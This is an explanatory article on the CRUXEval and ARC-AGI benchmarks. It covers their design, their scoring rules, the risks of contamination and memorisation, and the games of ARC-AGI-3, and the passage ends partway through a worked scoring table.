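# CRUXEval and ARC-AGI: what two tests of reasoning in language models measure

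## What kind of tests are CRUXEval and ARC-AGI?

CRUXEval and ARC-AGI are benchmarks, fixed sets of problems that researchers use to compare artificial intelligence systems. CRUXEval consists of short Python programs. The system has to predict what a program returns, or find an input that makes it return a given result. The first two versions of ARC-AGI consist of puzzles with small coloured grids, and the system has to work out from a few examples how one grid turns into another. Both benchmarks are meant to require reasoning, so that a system cannot solve the problems by recalling something it has seen before.

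Most of the systems researchers now test this way are large language models, which learn to produce text by processing enormous amounts of it. Their scores have risen quickly, and *PotARCin* (2026) describes the first version of ARC-AGI as close to saturation. How well a score measures reasoning depends on how the model arrived at its answers. It may have worked them out, or it may have been trained on the same problems or thousands like them.

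### Where the tests came from

ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is the older of the two tests. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published it in November 2019. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he objected to measuring progress by skill at particular tasks, such as chess. Skill at chess suggests that a person has a general capacity to learn, but a machine's developers can produce the same skill with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. Chollet proposed to define intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains at new tasks relative to its prior knowledge and experience. ARC was his first attempt to test this, with 1,000 tasks that each follow a different rule. The tasks are meant to require only "core knowledge priors", basic notions of objects, number, geometry and goals that people acquire as small children. According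 to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of the first formal competition, held in 2020 with 913 teams, solved about 20% of the private tasks by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, now runs the benchmark under the name ARC-AGI and has added a harder second version and a third made of interactive games.

*CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024), from a team at MIT and Meta, tests whether a model can follow what a program does when it runs. The standard benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, test only whether a model can write a short program from a description in ordinary language. CRUXEval uses 800 short functions, written by a language model, that a good programmer should be able to trace in about a minute without taking notes. The results gave some support to the idea that a model can get better at writing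 code without getting better at following it. WizardCoder, which its developers made by training the open model Code Llama further on material from OpenAI's GPT models, scored 73.2% on HumanEval, up from Code Llama's 53.7%, but did not significantly outperform Code Llama on CRUXEval. Among models without this kind of extra training, the two scores tended to rise together.

### Programs, inputs and outputs

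CRUXEval and ARC-AGI problems share a structure, though they look very different. Each has a program or rule *p*, an input *i* and an output *o*, such that *o* = *p*(*i*), and the solver must find whichever of the three is missing. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses this structure to generate training problems for a language model. It classes finding the output as deduction, finding the input as abduction and finding the program as induction.

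A tiny rule shows the difference: double each number in a list, then reverse the list.

| Task | What the solver sees | What is missing | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output prediction (CRUXEval) | The rule and the input [3, 1, 4] | The output | [8, 2, 6] |
| Input prediction (CRUXEval) | The rule and the output [10, 4] | An input | [2, 5] |
| Rule induction (ARC-AGI-1 and 2) | [1, 2, 3] → [6, 4, 2] and [5, 0] → [0, 10] | The rule | Double, then reverse |

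In output prediction, the solver only has to carry out the steps. Doubling [3, 1, 4] gives [6, 2, 8], and reversing that gives [8, 2, 6]. The difficulty is keeping track of the intermediate results without making a mistake.

In input prediction, the solver works backward from the output. Given [10, 4], it reverses the list to get [4, 10] and halves each number to get [2, 5]. Only one list of whole numbers works here, but many programs give the same output for several inputs. A function that sorts a list, for example, returns [1, 2, 3] for all six orderings of those numbers. CRUXEval accepts any input that produces the right output when the function is run.

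Rule induction differs because the examples never fully determine the rule. From [1, 2, 3] → [6, 4, 2] alone, a solver could equally conclude that the program doubles the numbers and sorts them from largest to smallest. The second example rules this out, since sorting would have given [10, 0]. Infinitely many programs still fit both examples, including one that returns the correct outputs for these two lists and an empty list for everything else. Zhao and colleagues therefore give the solver a short message about the program along with the examples. ARC-AGI gives no such hint and relies on the solver sharing the core knowledge priors. Chollet originally allowed three attempts at each test grid, partly because some tasks might be slightly ambiguous.

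ARC-AGI also checks the rule only indirectly. The solver receives a new input, in this case perhaps [4, 7, 1], and has to return [2, 14, 8] without having to state the rule. A rule-induction problem thus ends in an output prediction, using a rule the solver had to find. A solver can therefore produce correct outputs without finding the correct rule. *Unveiling the Magic of Code Reasoning through Reflective Hypothesis Decomposition and Amendment* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on MiniARC, a version of ARC with five-by-five grids. When the model predicted outputs directly, it got 28% of the individual grids right, but it got every test grid right in only 13% of the tasks.

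The division into deduction, induction and abduction goes back to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. As *Abductive functional programming, a semantic approach* (2017) summarises his view, a deduction is as certain as its premises, an induction always loses some certainty, and abduction is the weakest form of inference. These labels fit the tests only loosely, because Peirce's abduction leaves its conclusion in doubt, whereas anyone can confirm a proposed input by running the program. In the doubling example, the solver can deduce the input by working backward from the output.

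### Training and scoring

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes a large body of text and learns to predict each next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI pretrained its open model of the same name on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning then continues the training on chosen examples. For reasoning tasks, an example typically contains a question, a worked solution and an answer, and the training makes the model more likely to produce that solution and answer.

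In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts instead of learning from worked solutions. A checker compares each final answer *y* with the correct answer *y\**, and training adjusts the model to raise the expected reward *r*(*y*, *y\**). In the simplest case, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. CRUXEval-style problems suit this method well because a computer can check any answer by running the function, so they can be used for training as well as testing.

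Many recent models also write out intermediate reasoning, or a chain of thought, before the final answer. This should matter, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, because a single pass through the network performs a fixed amount of computation, but a problem may take any number of steps, and the right next step may depend on the result of the last. By writing down partial results, the model can continue for as long as the problem requires. When Gu and colleagues had GPT-4 reason step by step on CRUXEval, its score rose from 63% to 81% in output prediction and from 67% to 75% in input prediction.

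These percentages are pass@1 scores, the share of problems a model solves when it gets one answer per problem. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, Gu and colleagues averaged over 10 answers per problem for the GPT models and 100 for the others. They also report pass@5, which credits the model if any of five answers is correct. Scores depend on which 800 functions are in the test, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, so Gu and colleagues decline to rank a model at 47.9% above one at 46.5%. ARC-AGI allows two attempts at each test grid and gives credit only for an exact match.

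A more serious threat to any score is contamination, which occurs when a test's problems or answers, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. Machine learning researchers normally keep test data apart from training data. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) point out in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* that this is no longer realistic with trillions of tokens, and that even rephrased copies, which a search for matching phrases misses, can affect performance. Researchers must also judge what counts as a copy. When Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Code Llama on generated functions, they removed an example only if both the function and its input-output pair matched the benchmark, which they call weak decontamination.

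Nwadike and colleagues distinguish this leakage of test items from "task contamination", in which the model has seen many other problems of the same type. They imagine one model that has seen three school mathematics questions of a certain kind and another that has seen 10,000. The first may need real reasoning to solve a fourth, while the second may solve one more by something like muscle memory.

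The usual defence is a hidden test set, whose problems the organisers keep unpublished. CRUXEval has no hidden set, and its 800 functions are public. ARC-AGI-2 has two hidden sets of 120 tasks each. The organisers use the private set only for the offline competition. They use the semi-private set to test commercial models, which means sending the tasks to the companies' systems and creates some risk of a leak.

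Hidden sets protect well against leaked answers but less well against task contamination, because developers can still train on many puzzles that resemble the hidden ones. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, believe this has happened with the first two versions of ARC-AGI, whether by accident or design. Their evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, given only grids of numbers, referred in its reasoning to the colours that ARC assigns to those numbers, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. This is strong evidence that the model had seen ARC material, but it does not show how much the exposure helped, which Chollet and colleagues say they cannot measure.

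### What "memorisation" can mean

Critics of high scores often say that a model has memorised its answers, but the word covers at least three different things.

In the simplest case, a model recalls an answer. Researchers can detect this with a perturbation, a controlled change to a problem that makes the old answer wrong. *DS-1000* (2022), a benchmark of data-science programming, altered problems without making them harder for people, for example by replacing "max" with "min". OpenAI's model Codex-002 gave the answer to the original problem in 36% of the cases where the meaning had changed.

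A model can also reuse a stored procedure on a near copy of a problem it knows. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In the original problem, three of ten people sitting around a table are chosen at random to give presentations, and the probability that they sit in consecutive seats is 10/120, or 1/12. The altered version fixes the order of the presentations and requires the first presenter to sit next to the second, and the second next to the third. The second presenter must now be in the middle, which leaves 20 favourable arrangements out of 720, or 1/36. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed in 10 of 20 trials, and in 3 of those failures it reduced the new problem to the old one and answered 1/12.

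Across 18 models of the time, accuracy fell by roughly 10 to 25 percentage points on problems altered in this way. Part of that drop reflects harder problems, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, and their estimate of how many errors came from memorised methods is based on only 20 inspected errors per model. Still, the round-table case shows why a reused procedure is hard to spot, because the model gets full marks when the near copy needs the same method.

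Finally, a model may apply a general skill learned from many similar problems. Ruis and colleagues estimated which of 5 million pretraining documents had most influenced the answers of two language models. The answers to factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, often appeared in the 500 most influential documents (for 55% of the questions with the smaller model). The answers to questions about arithmetic, slopes and linear equations almost never did. The influential documents for these questions tended to demonstrate a method, in formulae or code, and the same documents influenced the answers to different questions of the same type. This is quite unlike looking up an answer, though the finding covers only simple mathematics and a sample of the training data.

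Many people would call this last ability reasoning, and the dispute is largely about whether they are right. Ruis and colleagues regard it as a generalisable strategy. Nwadike and colleagues reserve the word "reasoning" for a search in which both the choice of steps and the stopping point depend on the problem, and they class fluent handling of a familiar problem type as mere "comprehension". Zhao, Ji and colleagues doubt that there is a clear boundary between memory and reasoning, in people or in models. *Reason to Rote* (2025), a study of models that had memorised training examples with wrong answers, gives their doubt some mechanistic support. The internal circuits that carried out the general procedure appeared to be a subset of those behind the memorised answers, so the models seemed to build memorisation on top of the general procedure.

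Chollet ranks kinds of generalisation by how much new problems differ from old ones. "Local generalization" is handling new instances of a familiar task, which he accepts that ordinary machine learning can do. Broad generalisation covers situations within a domain that the system's creators did not foresee, and extreme generalisation covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. A skill learned from thousands of similar puzzles is near the bottom of this scale, however reliable it is.

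Where the line is drawn matters differently for the two benchmarks. People and models learn to follow a Python program step by step by practising on other programs, and Gu and colleagues regard this skill as a basic requirement for a code model. So recalled answers and misapplied procedures would undermine a CRUXEval score, but a general skill arguably would not. Chollet wanted ARC to be a game that nobody could practise for. A model trained on very large numbers of grid puzzles may gain a real skill that is general within that format, but its score would still be weak evidence of how efficiently it learns something new.

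## What does CRUXEval ask a model to do?

CRUXEval gives a model a short Python function and asks it to predict either an output (a task the benchmark labels CRUXEval-O) or an input (CRUXEval-I), without running the code. Gu and colleagues begin with a function that shows both tasks. With shorter variable names, it reads:

```python
def f(s):
    s = s.rstrip("a")
    s = s.rstrip("e")
    return s
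```

Python's `rstrip` removes every copy of a given character from the end of a string, stopping at the first different character. So this function strips any "a"s from the end, then any "e"s from the end of what remains.

The output question is what f returns for "xxxxaaee". The string ends in "e", so the first line, which strips "a"s from the end, removes nothing. The second line strips the two "e"s, and f returns "xxxxaa". GPT-4 answered "xxxx", which would be correct if the two lines were in the opposite order.

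The input question is which string makes f return "xxxxaa". GPT-4 correctly answered "xxxxaae". The first line leaves this string unchanged because it ends in "e", and the second line removes the "e". The string "xxxxaa" itself fails because the first line strips its two "a"s and the function returns "xxxx". A valid input needs at least one "e" after "xxxxaa" so that the first line doesn't strip those "a"s. Any number of "a"s may follow the "e"s, since the first line removes them, so there are infinitely many correct answers.

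GPT-4 therefore got one question right and the other wrong on the same four lines of code. This was not unusual. Models that did well on one task tended to do well on the other, but Gu and colleagues found little or no correlation between the difficulty of the two questions about the same function.

### Building the benchmark

Code Llama 34B, a Meta model with 34 billion parameters, wrote the 800 functions. In each prompt, the researchers named one of 69 methods in Python's standard library (47 for strings, 11 for dictionaries and 11 for lists), gave two handwritten examples, and told the model to write a function that used the method, along with five test inputs. When every prompt had the same two examples, about 60,000 attempts produced only about 5,000 different functions. The researchers then wrote ten examples and rotated them in 25 pairs, which produced 102,000 functions and 489,306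 input-output pairs. The model wrote the functions and inputs, but the outputs came from running the code, so the correct answers do not depend on anyone's reasoning.

Using random-looking strings instead of common words in the handwritten examples made the benchmark significantly harder. In an early trial with a different prompt and looser filters, the team also had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write the problems. Code Llama 34B scored 52% on input prediction and 51% on output prediction with those problems, compared with 30% and 25% on problems it had written itself. Gu and colleagues attributed the difference to GPT-3.5's predictable inputs, such as "abcde" where Code Llama might write "mai2!". A model can sometimes guess what happens to "abcde" without following the code.

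In the same trial, the team checked whether Code Llama had an advantage on problems it had written. Code Llama 13B, Code Llama 34B and GPT-3.5 ranked in the same order in every comparison, whichever model had written the problems.

The team then filtered the candidates so that a person could solve them without taking notes.

| Requirement | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The code has 75 to 300 characters and uses all its arguments | Keep the functions short |
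| No floating-point numbers, division or exponentials, and at least one number no larger than 3 in other integer operations | Avoid testing arithmetic |
| At least one argument of length 3 or less in string and list operations | Limit what the solver must remember |
| The function finishes within two seconds, without errors | Exclude long computations |
| No imports, randomness, reliance on the order of a set, or side effects | Make the output the same on every run |

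The filters are approximate. One of the 800 functions takes 3,175 steps to run, where a step is roughly one basic operation of the Python interpreter. Gu and colleagues believe a computer science graduate could solve the problems, but they report no human score.

CRUXEval's 800 problems are a random sample of the candidates that passed. A smaller test is quicker and cheaper to run, and HumanEval has only 164 problems, but a test that is too small can put two models in the wrong order by chance. To find a safe size, the researchers repeatedly drew random subsets of different sizes from about 1,700 problems and checked how often the order of two models flipped. They found that 800 problems were enough to reliably tell Code Llama 34B from the 13B version, and Code Llama with chain of thought from Code Llama without it.

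At that size, the choice of problems produces the standard deviation of about 1.5 points mentioned earlier, while randomness in a model's answers adds only about 0.2. The larger figure is close to the roughly 1.8 points expected for 800 independent problems, each with an even chance of success (√(0.25/800)). The standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of problems, so halving it would take 3,200 problems. Comparisons between two models are usually more precise than this suggests, because both are tested on the same problems and tend to fail the same ones. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), a later report on a family of open code models, treats a small deficit against a rival on input prediction as noise.

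### Scoring by running the code

A program checks each answer by running the function, so a proposed input does not have to match the one stored in the benchmark. In the `rstrip` example, "xxxxaae" and "xxxxaaeee" would both be correct.

A model may answer with any input that produces the given output, which sometimes makes input prediction easier than it looks. One function replaces letters according to a table and repeats this as long as the string contains an "a". The model has to find an input that makes it return "biec". Since "biec" has no "a", the function returns it unchanged, so "biec" is a correct input. GPT-4 instead tried to reverse the table and proposed "baec", which the function turns into "boic".

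The labels I and O cause some confusion in later work. In CRUXEval, the letter stands for what the model has to predict, but the text of the *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024), on a family of code models from Alibaba, reverses the two, using CRUXEval-I for predicting the output and CRUXEval-O for predicting the input. The report's results table has columns headed "Input" and "Output", which probably follow the original usage, since the larger models score higher under "Output", as GPT-4 did with chain of thought. The 32B model scores 62.5 under "Input" and 69.4 under "Output", so a reader who relied on the text would probably match each score to the wrong task.

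### The first results

Gu and colleagues published their results in January 2024, using versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from October 2023. The scores are now mainly of historical interest, because current models do far better. The table gives pass@1 scores for the four models the team tested both with and without chain of thought (CoT).

| Model | Input prediction | Input, with CoT | Output prediction | Output, with CoT |
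|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67.1% | 74.8% | 63.4% | 81.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.2% | 49.1% | 50.0% | 63.3% |
| Code Llama 34B | 46.5% | 50.4% | 41.1% | 46.0% |
| Code Llama 13B | 39.0% | 39.1% | 38.4% | 39.3% |

Without chain of thought, no open model reached 50% on either task. Chain of thought helped GPT-4 much more on output prediction than on input prediction. It raised GPT-3.5's score by 13.3 points on output prediction but did not raise it on input prediction.

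Another example in the paper is a function that takes a list of numbers and adds copies of some of them to the end. Starting from [2, 6, 1, 3, 1], it copies the fourth number from the end, then the third from the end, then the second, then the last. The list grows with every copy, so the model has to count each position from the new end.

| Position copied | Number | List afterwards |
|---|---|---|
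| Fourth from the end | 6 | [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6] |
| Third from the end | 3 | [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3] |
| Second from the end | 6 | [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3, 6] |
| Last | 6 | [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3, 6, 6] |

GPT-4 answered [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 1, 3, 1]. It had copied the last four numbers of the original list, as if the list were not growing. The table above is an execution trace, a step-by-step record of the program's variables. A model that writes out such a trace can count from the right place each time, and the trace is all it needs to predict the output.

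In input prediction on this function, the model sees the final nine numbers and has to find the starting list. The function only adds to the end of the list and turns n numbers into 2n − 1, so the starting list must be the first five of the nine. Finding the answer this way requires almost no tracing of the code. GPT-4 answered [2, 6, 1], which is wrong because the function would turn it into a list of only five numbers.

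Gu and colleagues give much the same explanation for the gap: input prediction takes harder reasoning than output prediction, which only requires carrying out steps. They present this as intuition and did not test it separately. They also observed that GPT-4 often checked a wrong input in its chain of thought and declared it correct. They suspect that poor tracing was not the only cause and that the model was also biased towards accepting an answer it had already found.

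Chain of thought also caused some errors. One function replaces any run of five 7s in a phone number with "seg". Without chain of thought, GPT-4 correctly turned "7747777722" into "774seg22". With it, GPT-4 said the number contained no such run and returned it unchanged. Code Llama and GPT-3.5 each failed many problems with chain of thought that they solved without it, but GPT-4 failed few such problems.

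### What GPT-4 got wrong

Gu and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten attempts at each problem with chain of thought. It failed all ten on 54 output predictions and 65 input predictions, including both predictions for 22 functions. The team checked those 22 by hand to see whether the problems were unreasonable. Most were simple, although two required counting to about 30 and two more required simulating a loop over several steps.

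One of the output failures involves a function that returns "Half Life" if a number lies between 0 and 1000 and is not 6174, and "Not found" otherwise. For 6173 the answer is "Not found", but GPT-4 consistently answered "Half Life" because it reasoned that 6173 is less than 1000. Splitting the condition into two comparisons did not help, and neither did changing the returned words. When asked directly whether 6173 is less than 1000, GPT-4 answered correctly. Some weaker models occasionally got the problem right, but this is weak evidence of their ability because there are only two possible answers.

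GPT-4 also failed at both output prediction and input prediction on a function with a misleading variable name. The function takes arguments named `prefix` and `s` and returns `str.removeprefix(prefix, s)`, which removes the second string from the start of the first. So `prefix` is the text to be trimmed, and `s` is the prefix to remove. Given "hymi" and "hymifulhxhzpnyihyf", the function returns "hymi" unchanged, because "hymi" does not begin with the longer string. GPT-4 answered "fulhxhzpnyihyf", the result of removing "hymi" from the start of the longer string. On input prediction, one of its answers was an empty string followed by "hymi", which would have been correct with the two arguments swapped.

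Gu and colleagues suggest that the name `prefix` may have misled GPT-4. If so, the model relied on what the names implied about the function, when following the code alone would have given the right answer. The 6173 error is more like a slip in the chain of thought, since GPT-4 made the same comparison correctly when asked about it separately. The team found several errors of this kind.

Slips of this kind were also the most common errors in a smaller model, Alibaba's open Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. *CodeReasoner* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) examined 50 randomly chosen output predictions that the model had got wrong. In 47 of them, the model described the function correctly but made a mistake while simulating it. In the other three, it misunderstood the code. One of the 47 involved the letter-replacing function described above. Given "biec" as input, the model correctly explained that the loop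 runs only while the string contains an "a", then stated that "biec" contains one. The sample is small, and the researchers sorted the errors by hand.

CRUXEval also requires knowledge of Python, because a model cannot trace a program without knowing what its methods do. The hardest methods for models included `rsplit`, `maketrans` and `rfind`, which Gu and colleagues describe as relatively obscure and suspect are rare in training data.

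### Later tests that ask for more

Several later benchmarks extend the basic design in different ways. *CRUXEval-X* (Xu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) extends the problems from Python to 19 programming languages. Language models translated each function, a program ran the translation on translated test cases, and the models used any error messages to fix it. The final test uses 500 functions that work in all 19 languages. GPT-4o, the strongest OpenAI model in the comparison, scored around 70%. Some skill carried over to languages a model had not been trained on. For example, phi-1, a small model trained only on Python, solved 23.6% of the input predictions in Perl, compared with 11.8% in Python.

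REval, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM*, also tests whether a model can predict what happens while a program runs. For a given input, the model must predict whether a particular line will run, what value and type a variable has after that line, which line runs next, and what the program returns. Chen and colleagues reason that each answer depends on the ones before it, so a model that gets a later question right after failing an earlier one is inconsistent. Their consistency score gives 1 point for four correct answers, 1/2 if only the last is wrong, 1/4 if only the first two are right, and 1/8 if only the first is right. Any other pattern scores 0, and they scale the average to 100.

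By this measure, GPT-4 Turbo scored 42.5 and no open model reached 20. Across 15 models, average accuracy was 62% for the final output but only 19% for the next line. Chen and colleagues regard this as a serious weakness, since models often gave the right output without being able to say how the program produced it. But part of the gap may come from how they posed the questions. The models answered without chain of thought. When CodeLlama-7B-Instruct reasoned step by step, its accuracy on the next line rose from 10.8% to 21.4%, while its accuracy on the output fell from 62.6% to 55.8%. Some of the programs also came from HumanEval, which had been public since 2021, so some models may have already seen the expected outputs.

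Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) designed *LiveCodeBench* to reduce that risk. Its code execution task uses CRUXEval's output prediction format, but the programs are solutions to programming contest problems with recorded release dates, so researchers can limit a test to problems released after a model's training data ends. A companion task, test output prediction, gives the model a contest problem in ordinary language and an input, but no program. The model has to work out what a correct program would do and state its output.

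*Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (2025) develops input prediction further with PathEval, which compares language models with symbolic execution tools. These tools treat a program's inputs as unknowns and solve for values that lead to a chosen result.

CRUXEval is still used alongside its successors. In *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning*, Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested models on output prediction using CRUXEval's 800 problems, 479 from LiveCodeBench and 651 from REval. Before any further training, and given one worked example, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct scored 69% on CRUXEval, 68% on LiveCodeBench and 74% on REval. For this model, at least, CRUXEval's functions, which a language model wrote around Python's built-in methods, were about as hard to follow as solutions to contest problems.

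## What does ARC-AGI ask a model to do, and how is it scored?

In CRUXEval, the solver can read the program. In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, it sees only a few examples of what an unstated rule does to a grid and has to apply that rule to a new grid. In the third version, the solver gets no examples and has to learn the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it.

### A worked puzzle

The puzzle below is an illustration and not a real ARC-AGI task. Each number stands for a colour, and 0 is the background.

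```text
Example 1, input      Example 1, output
5 5 0 0               2 2 0 0
5 0 0 0               2 0 0 0
0 0 0 0               0 0 0 0
0 0 0 2               0 0 0 0

Example 2, input      Example 2, output
0 0 0 3               0 0 0 0
0 5 0 0               0 3 0 0
0 5 5 0               0 3 3 0
0 0 0 0               0 0 0 0

Test input
4 0 0 5 0
0 0 5 5 5
0 0 0 0 0
```

Each input contains a shape in colour 5 and a single cell of some other colour. In the output, the shape has the single cell's colour and the single cell has disappeared. For the test input, this rule gives:

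```text
0 0 0 4 0
0 0 4 4 4
0 0 0 0 0
```

The first example alone also fits a rule that always turns the shape into colour 2, but the second example rules that out. Neither example has a five-column grid or a four-cell shape, so the solver has to assume that the grid's width and the number of cells in the shape don't matter. The core knowledge priors support that assumption, since a person sees the touching cells as one object, even when its colour changes.

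Real tasks have the same structure. The ARC Prize Foundation (ARC Prize) stores each task as a file with two to ten example pairs, typically three, and one to three test inputs. Grids range from 1×1 to 30×30 cells and use up to ten colours. In the original tasks, the median grid was 9 cells high and 10 wide. People see coloured squares, while language models usually receive rows of numbers like those above.

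### How the marking works

The solver has to choose the size of the output grid as well as the colour of every cell. A single wrong cell makes the whole grid wrong. In the puzzle above, a solver that recoloured the shape but left the 4 in the corner would get 14 of the 15 cells right and score zero.

The solver may submit two grids for each test input and gets credit if either is correct. ARC Prize (2025) explains that some tasks are ambiguous on purpose and need two guesses, and that a second attempt also protects against accidental ambiguity and mistakes in the data. If the test input above had contained a single 4 and a single 6, the examples would not show which colour the shape should take, so the solver could submit one grid in each colour.

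The rule for scoring tasks with more than one test grid has changed. Chollet originally gave credit for a task only if the solver got every test grid right. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the score is now the average over all test grids. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) describes a slightly different average, in which each task contributes the fraction of its test grids that the solver got right.

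Suppose a solver attempts two tasks. The first has one test grid, which the solver gets right, and the second has two, of which it gets one right. Its score is 50% under the original rule, 67% as an average over grids and 75% as an average over tasks. The 120 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2 have 172 test grids in total, so the choice of rule can change a score noticeably.

ARC-AGI scores are also less precise than CRUXEval scores because the test sets are smaller. If a model had an independent, even chance on each of 120 tasks, the choice of tasks would produce a standard deviation of about 4.6 points (√(0.25/120)), compared with 1.8 points for CRUXEval's 800 problems. Randomness in the model's answers adds to this. When Nguyen and Trinh repeatedly ran identical configurations of a small model on the same 120 tasks, the standard deviation was 1.94 points. ARC Prize bases its official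 results on a single run.

### ARC-AGI-1

Chollet's original data set has 400 training tasks, 400 public evaluation tasks and 200 hidden tasks. The organisers used 100 of the hidden tasks in the competitions from 2020 to 2024, according to *MADIL* (2025). The other 100 became the semi-private set, which the foundation introduced in mid-2024 to test commercial models.

No task depends on having solved another, so the training tasks are mainly for practice and for developing software. All a solver needs in advance is the core knowledge, which Chollet spells out in some detail:

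- Cells that touch or share a colour can form an object. An object persists when noise or another object partly hides it, and objects can affect each other by contact.
- Numbers involve counting, comparing, sorting, adding and subtracting, with quantities below about ten.
- Geometry covers lines, symmetry, rotation, changes of scale, and the difference between inside and outside.
- Many output grids look like the end of a purposeful process, such as a line that travels until it hits an obstacle and turns.

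The tasks contain no language and no pictures of real things. People made most of them by hand. Chollet didn't want one program to generate them all, because a developer who worked out that program could solve every task without any broader ability.

This did not protect the tasks from brute-force search. To solve the puzzle above this way, a programmer writes a library of small operations, such as "find the largest object", "find the single cell", "recolour" and "delete". A computer then tries every short chain of operations until one reproduces both examples, and runs that chain on the test input. The winner of the 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private tasks. But 49% of the tasks were solved by at least one team that year (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC-AGI-2*), and most of the successful entries used some form of brute-force search. Nearly half of the private tasks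 might therefore test computing power more than abstract reasoning.

Chollet and colleagues list other flaws. Most tasks were too easy to separate able people from very able ones. The public evaluation tasks were generally easier than the private ones, which made scores on the two sets hard to compare. The foundation had little human data of its own for the hidden tasks beyond the scores of two people, 97% and 98%.

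### ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the grid format but changes the tasks. Its public training set has 1,000 tasks, some of them from the first version. It also has three evaluation sets of 120 tasks each, one public, one semi-private and one private. The evaluation sets exclude every old task that an entrant solved in the 2020 competition.

Chollet and colleagues also wrote new tasks that combine several rules, which makes blind search take much more computation. A library of 100 operations gives a million chains of three operations and a trillion chains of six. They describe four ways of combining rules.

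| Type of task | Example |
|---|---|
| Several rules at once | Crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects, and fit each one into the hole with the same shape |
| Steps that depend on earlier steps | Place a series of objects, where the position of each depends on where the last one went |
| Rules that depend on context | Stack shapes on the left or the right, depending on a cue such as the colour of their outline |
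| Symbols with a meaning defined in the task | Use rectangles with holes as a key that gives the colour for every shape with the same number of holes |

The puzzle above has one rule. A designer might make it more like ARC-AGI-2 by also having the shape slide to the left edge if the single cell is red and to the right edge if it is blue, then repeating this for several shapes that block each other.

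Tasks in the second version generally have larger grids and more objects. Testers took 2.7 minutes on average to complete one, while they had often solved tasks from the first version almost immediately. *ARC-AGI-3* gives averages of about 30 seconds for the first version and 300 seconds for the second.

The organisers also checked that the tasks differ from one another. If reviewers thought a single program would probably solve two tasks, they treated one as redundant. To make scores on the three evaluation sets comparable, the organisers divided the tasks so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between sets. They did not calibrate the training set this way, and did not test all of its tasks on people.

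### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 short games. The screen is a 64×64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn, the player sees the screen and takes one action. Each game uses some or all of seven actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on a chosen cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. The player can also reset, which restarts only the current level and counts as an action, according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026).

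Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The instructions for a model begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The rest only explains how to reply. The human testers received the same instructions. ARC Prize uses this set-up to test whether a player can explore, build a model of how the game works, infer the goal, and plan.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the public game tu93, for example, as maze-like, with guards and moving patrols. A new player would have to press keys to find out what they do, work out from the results how the guards and patrols behave, guess what completes the level, and then find a safe route.

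Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned. According to *Schema* (2026), the 25 public games have 183 levels. The designers again rely on core knowledge, which now includes simple physics and the idea that some objects pursue goals. They exclude numbers, letters, recognisable pictures such as keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go".

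The organisers tested whether luck could win a game by having programs press buttons at random. They aimed for levels that random play wins less than once in 10,000 attempts, but they allow a higher chance of winning on tutorial levels. For example, random play wins the first level of the game ls20 once in 355 attempts.

They also compared the games for originality. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than their separate solutions combined.

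### Scoring the games

The score for ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions that takes, compared with people who are new to the game. ARC Prize calls it Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. Let *h* be the human baseline for a level and *a* the number of actions the AI system took. For a game with *n* levels, of which the system completes the first *k*, the calculation is:

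```text
level score  S = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15
             S = 0 for a level the system did not complete

game score   = the smaller of
               (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)
               (1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

total score  = the average of all game scores
```

Each level is weighted by its number, so the sixth level counts six times as much as the first. The last fraction in the game score is a ceiling that depends only on how many levels the system completed.

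The table works through an invented game with six levels, in which the system completes five.

| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | System's actions | (*h*/*a*)² | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.56 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
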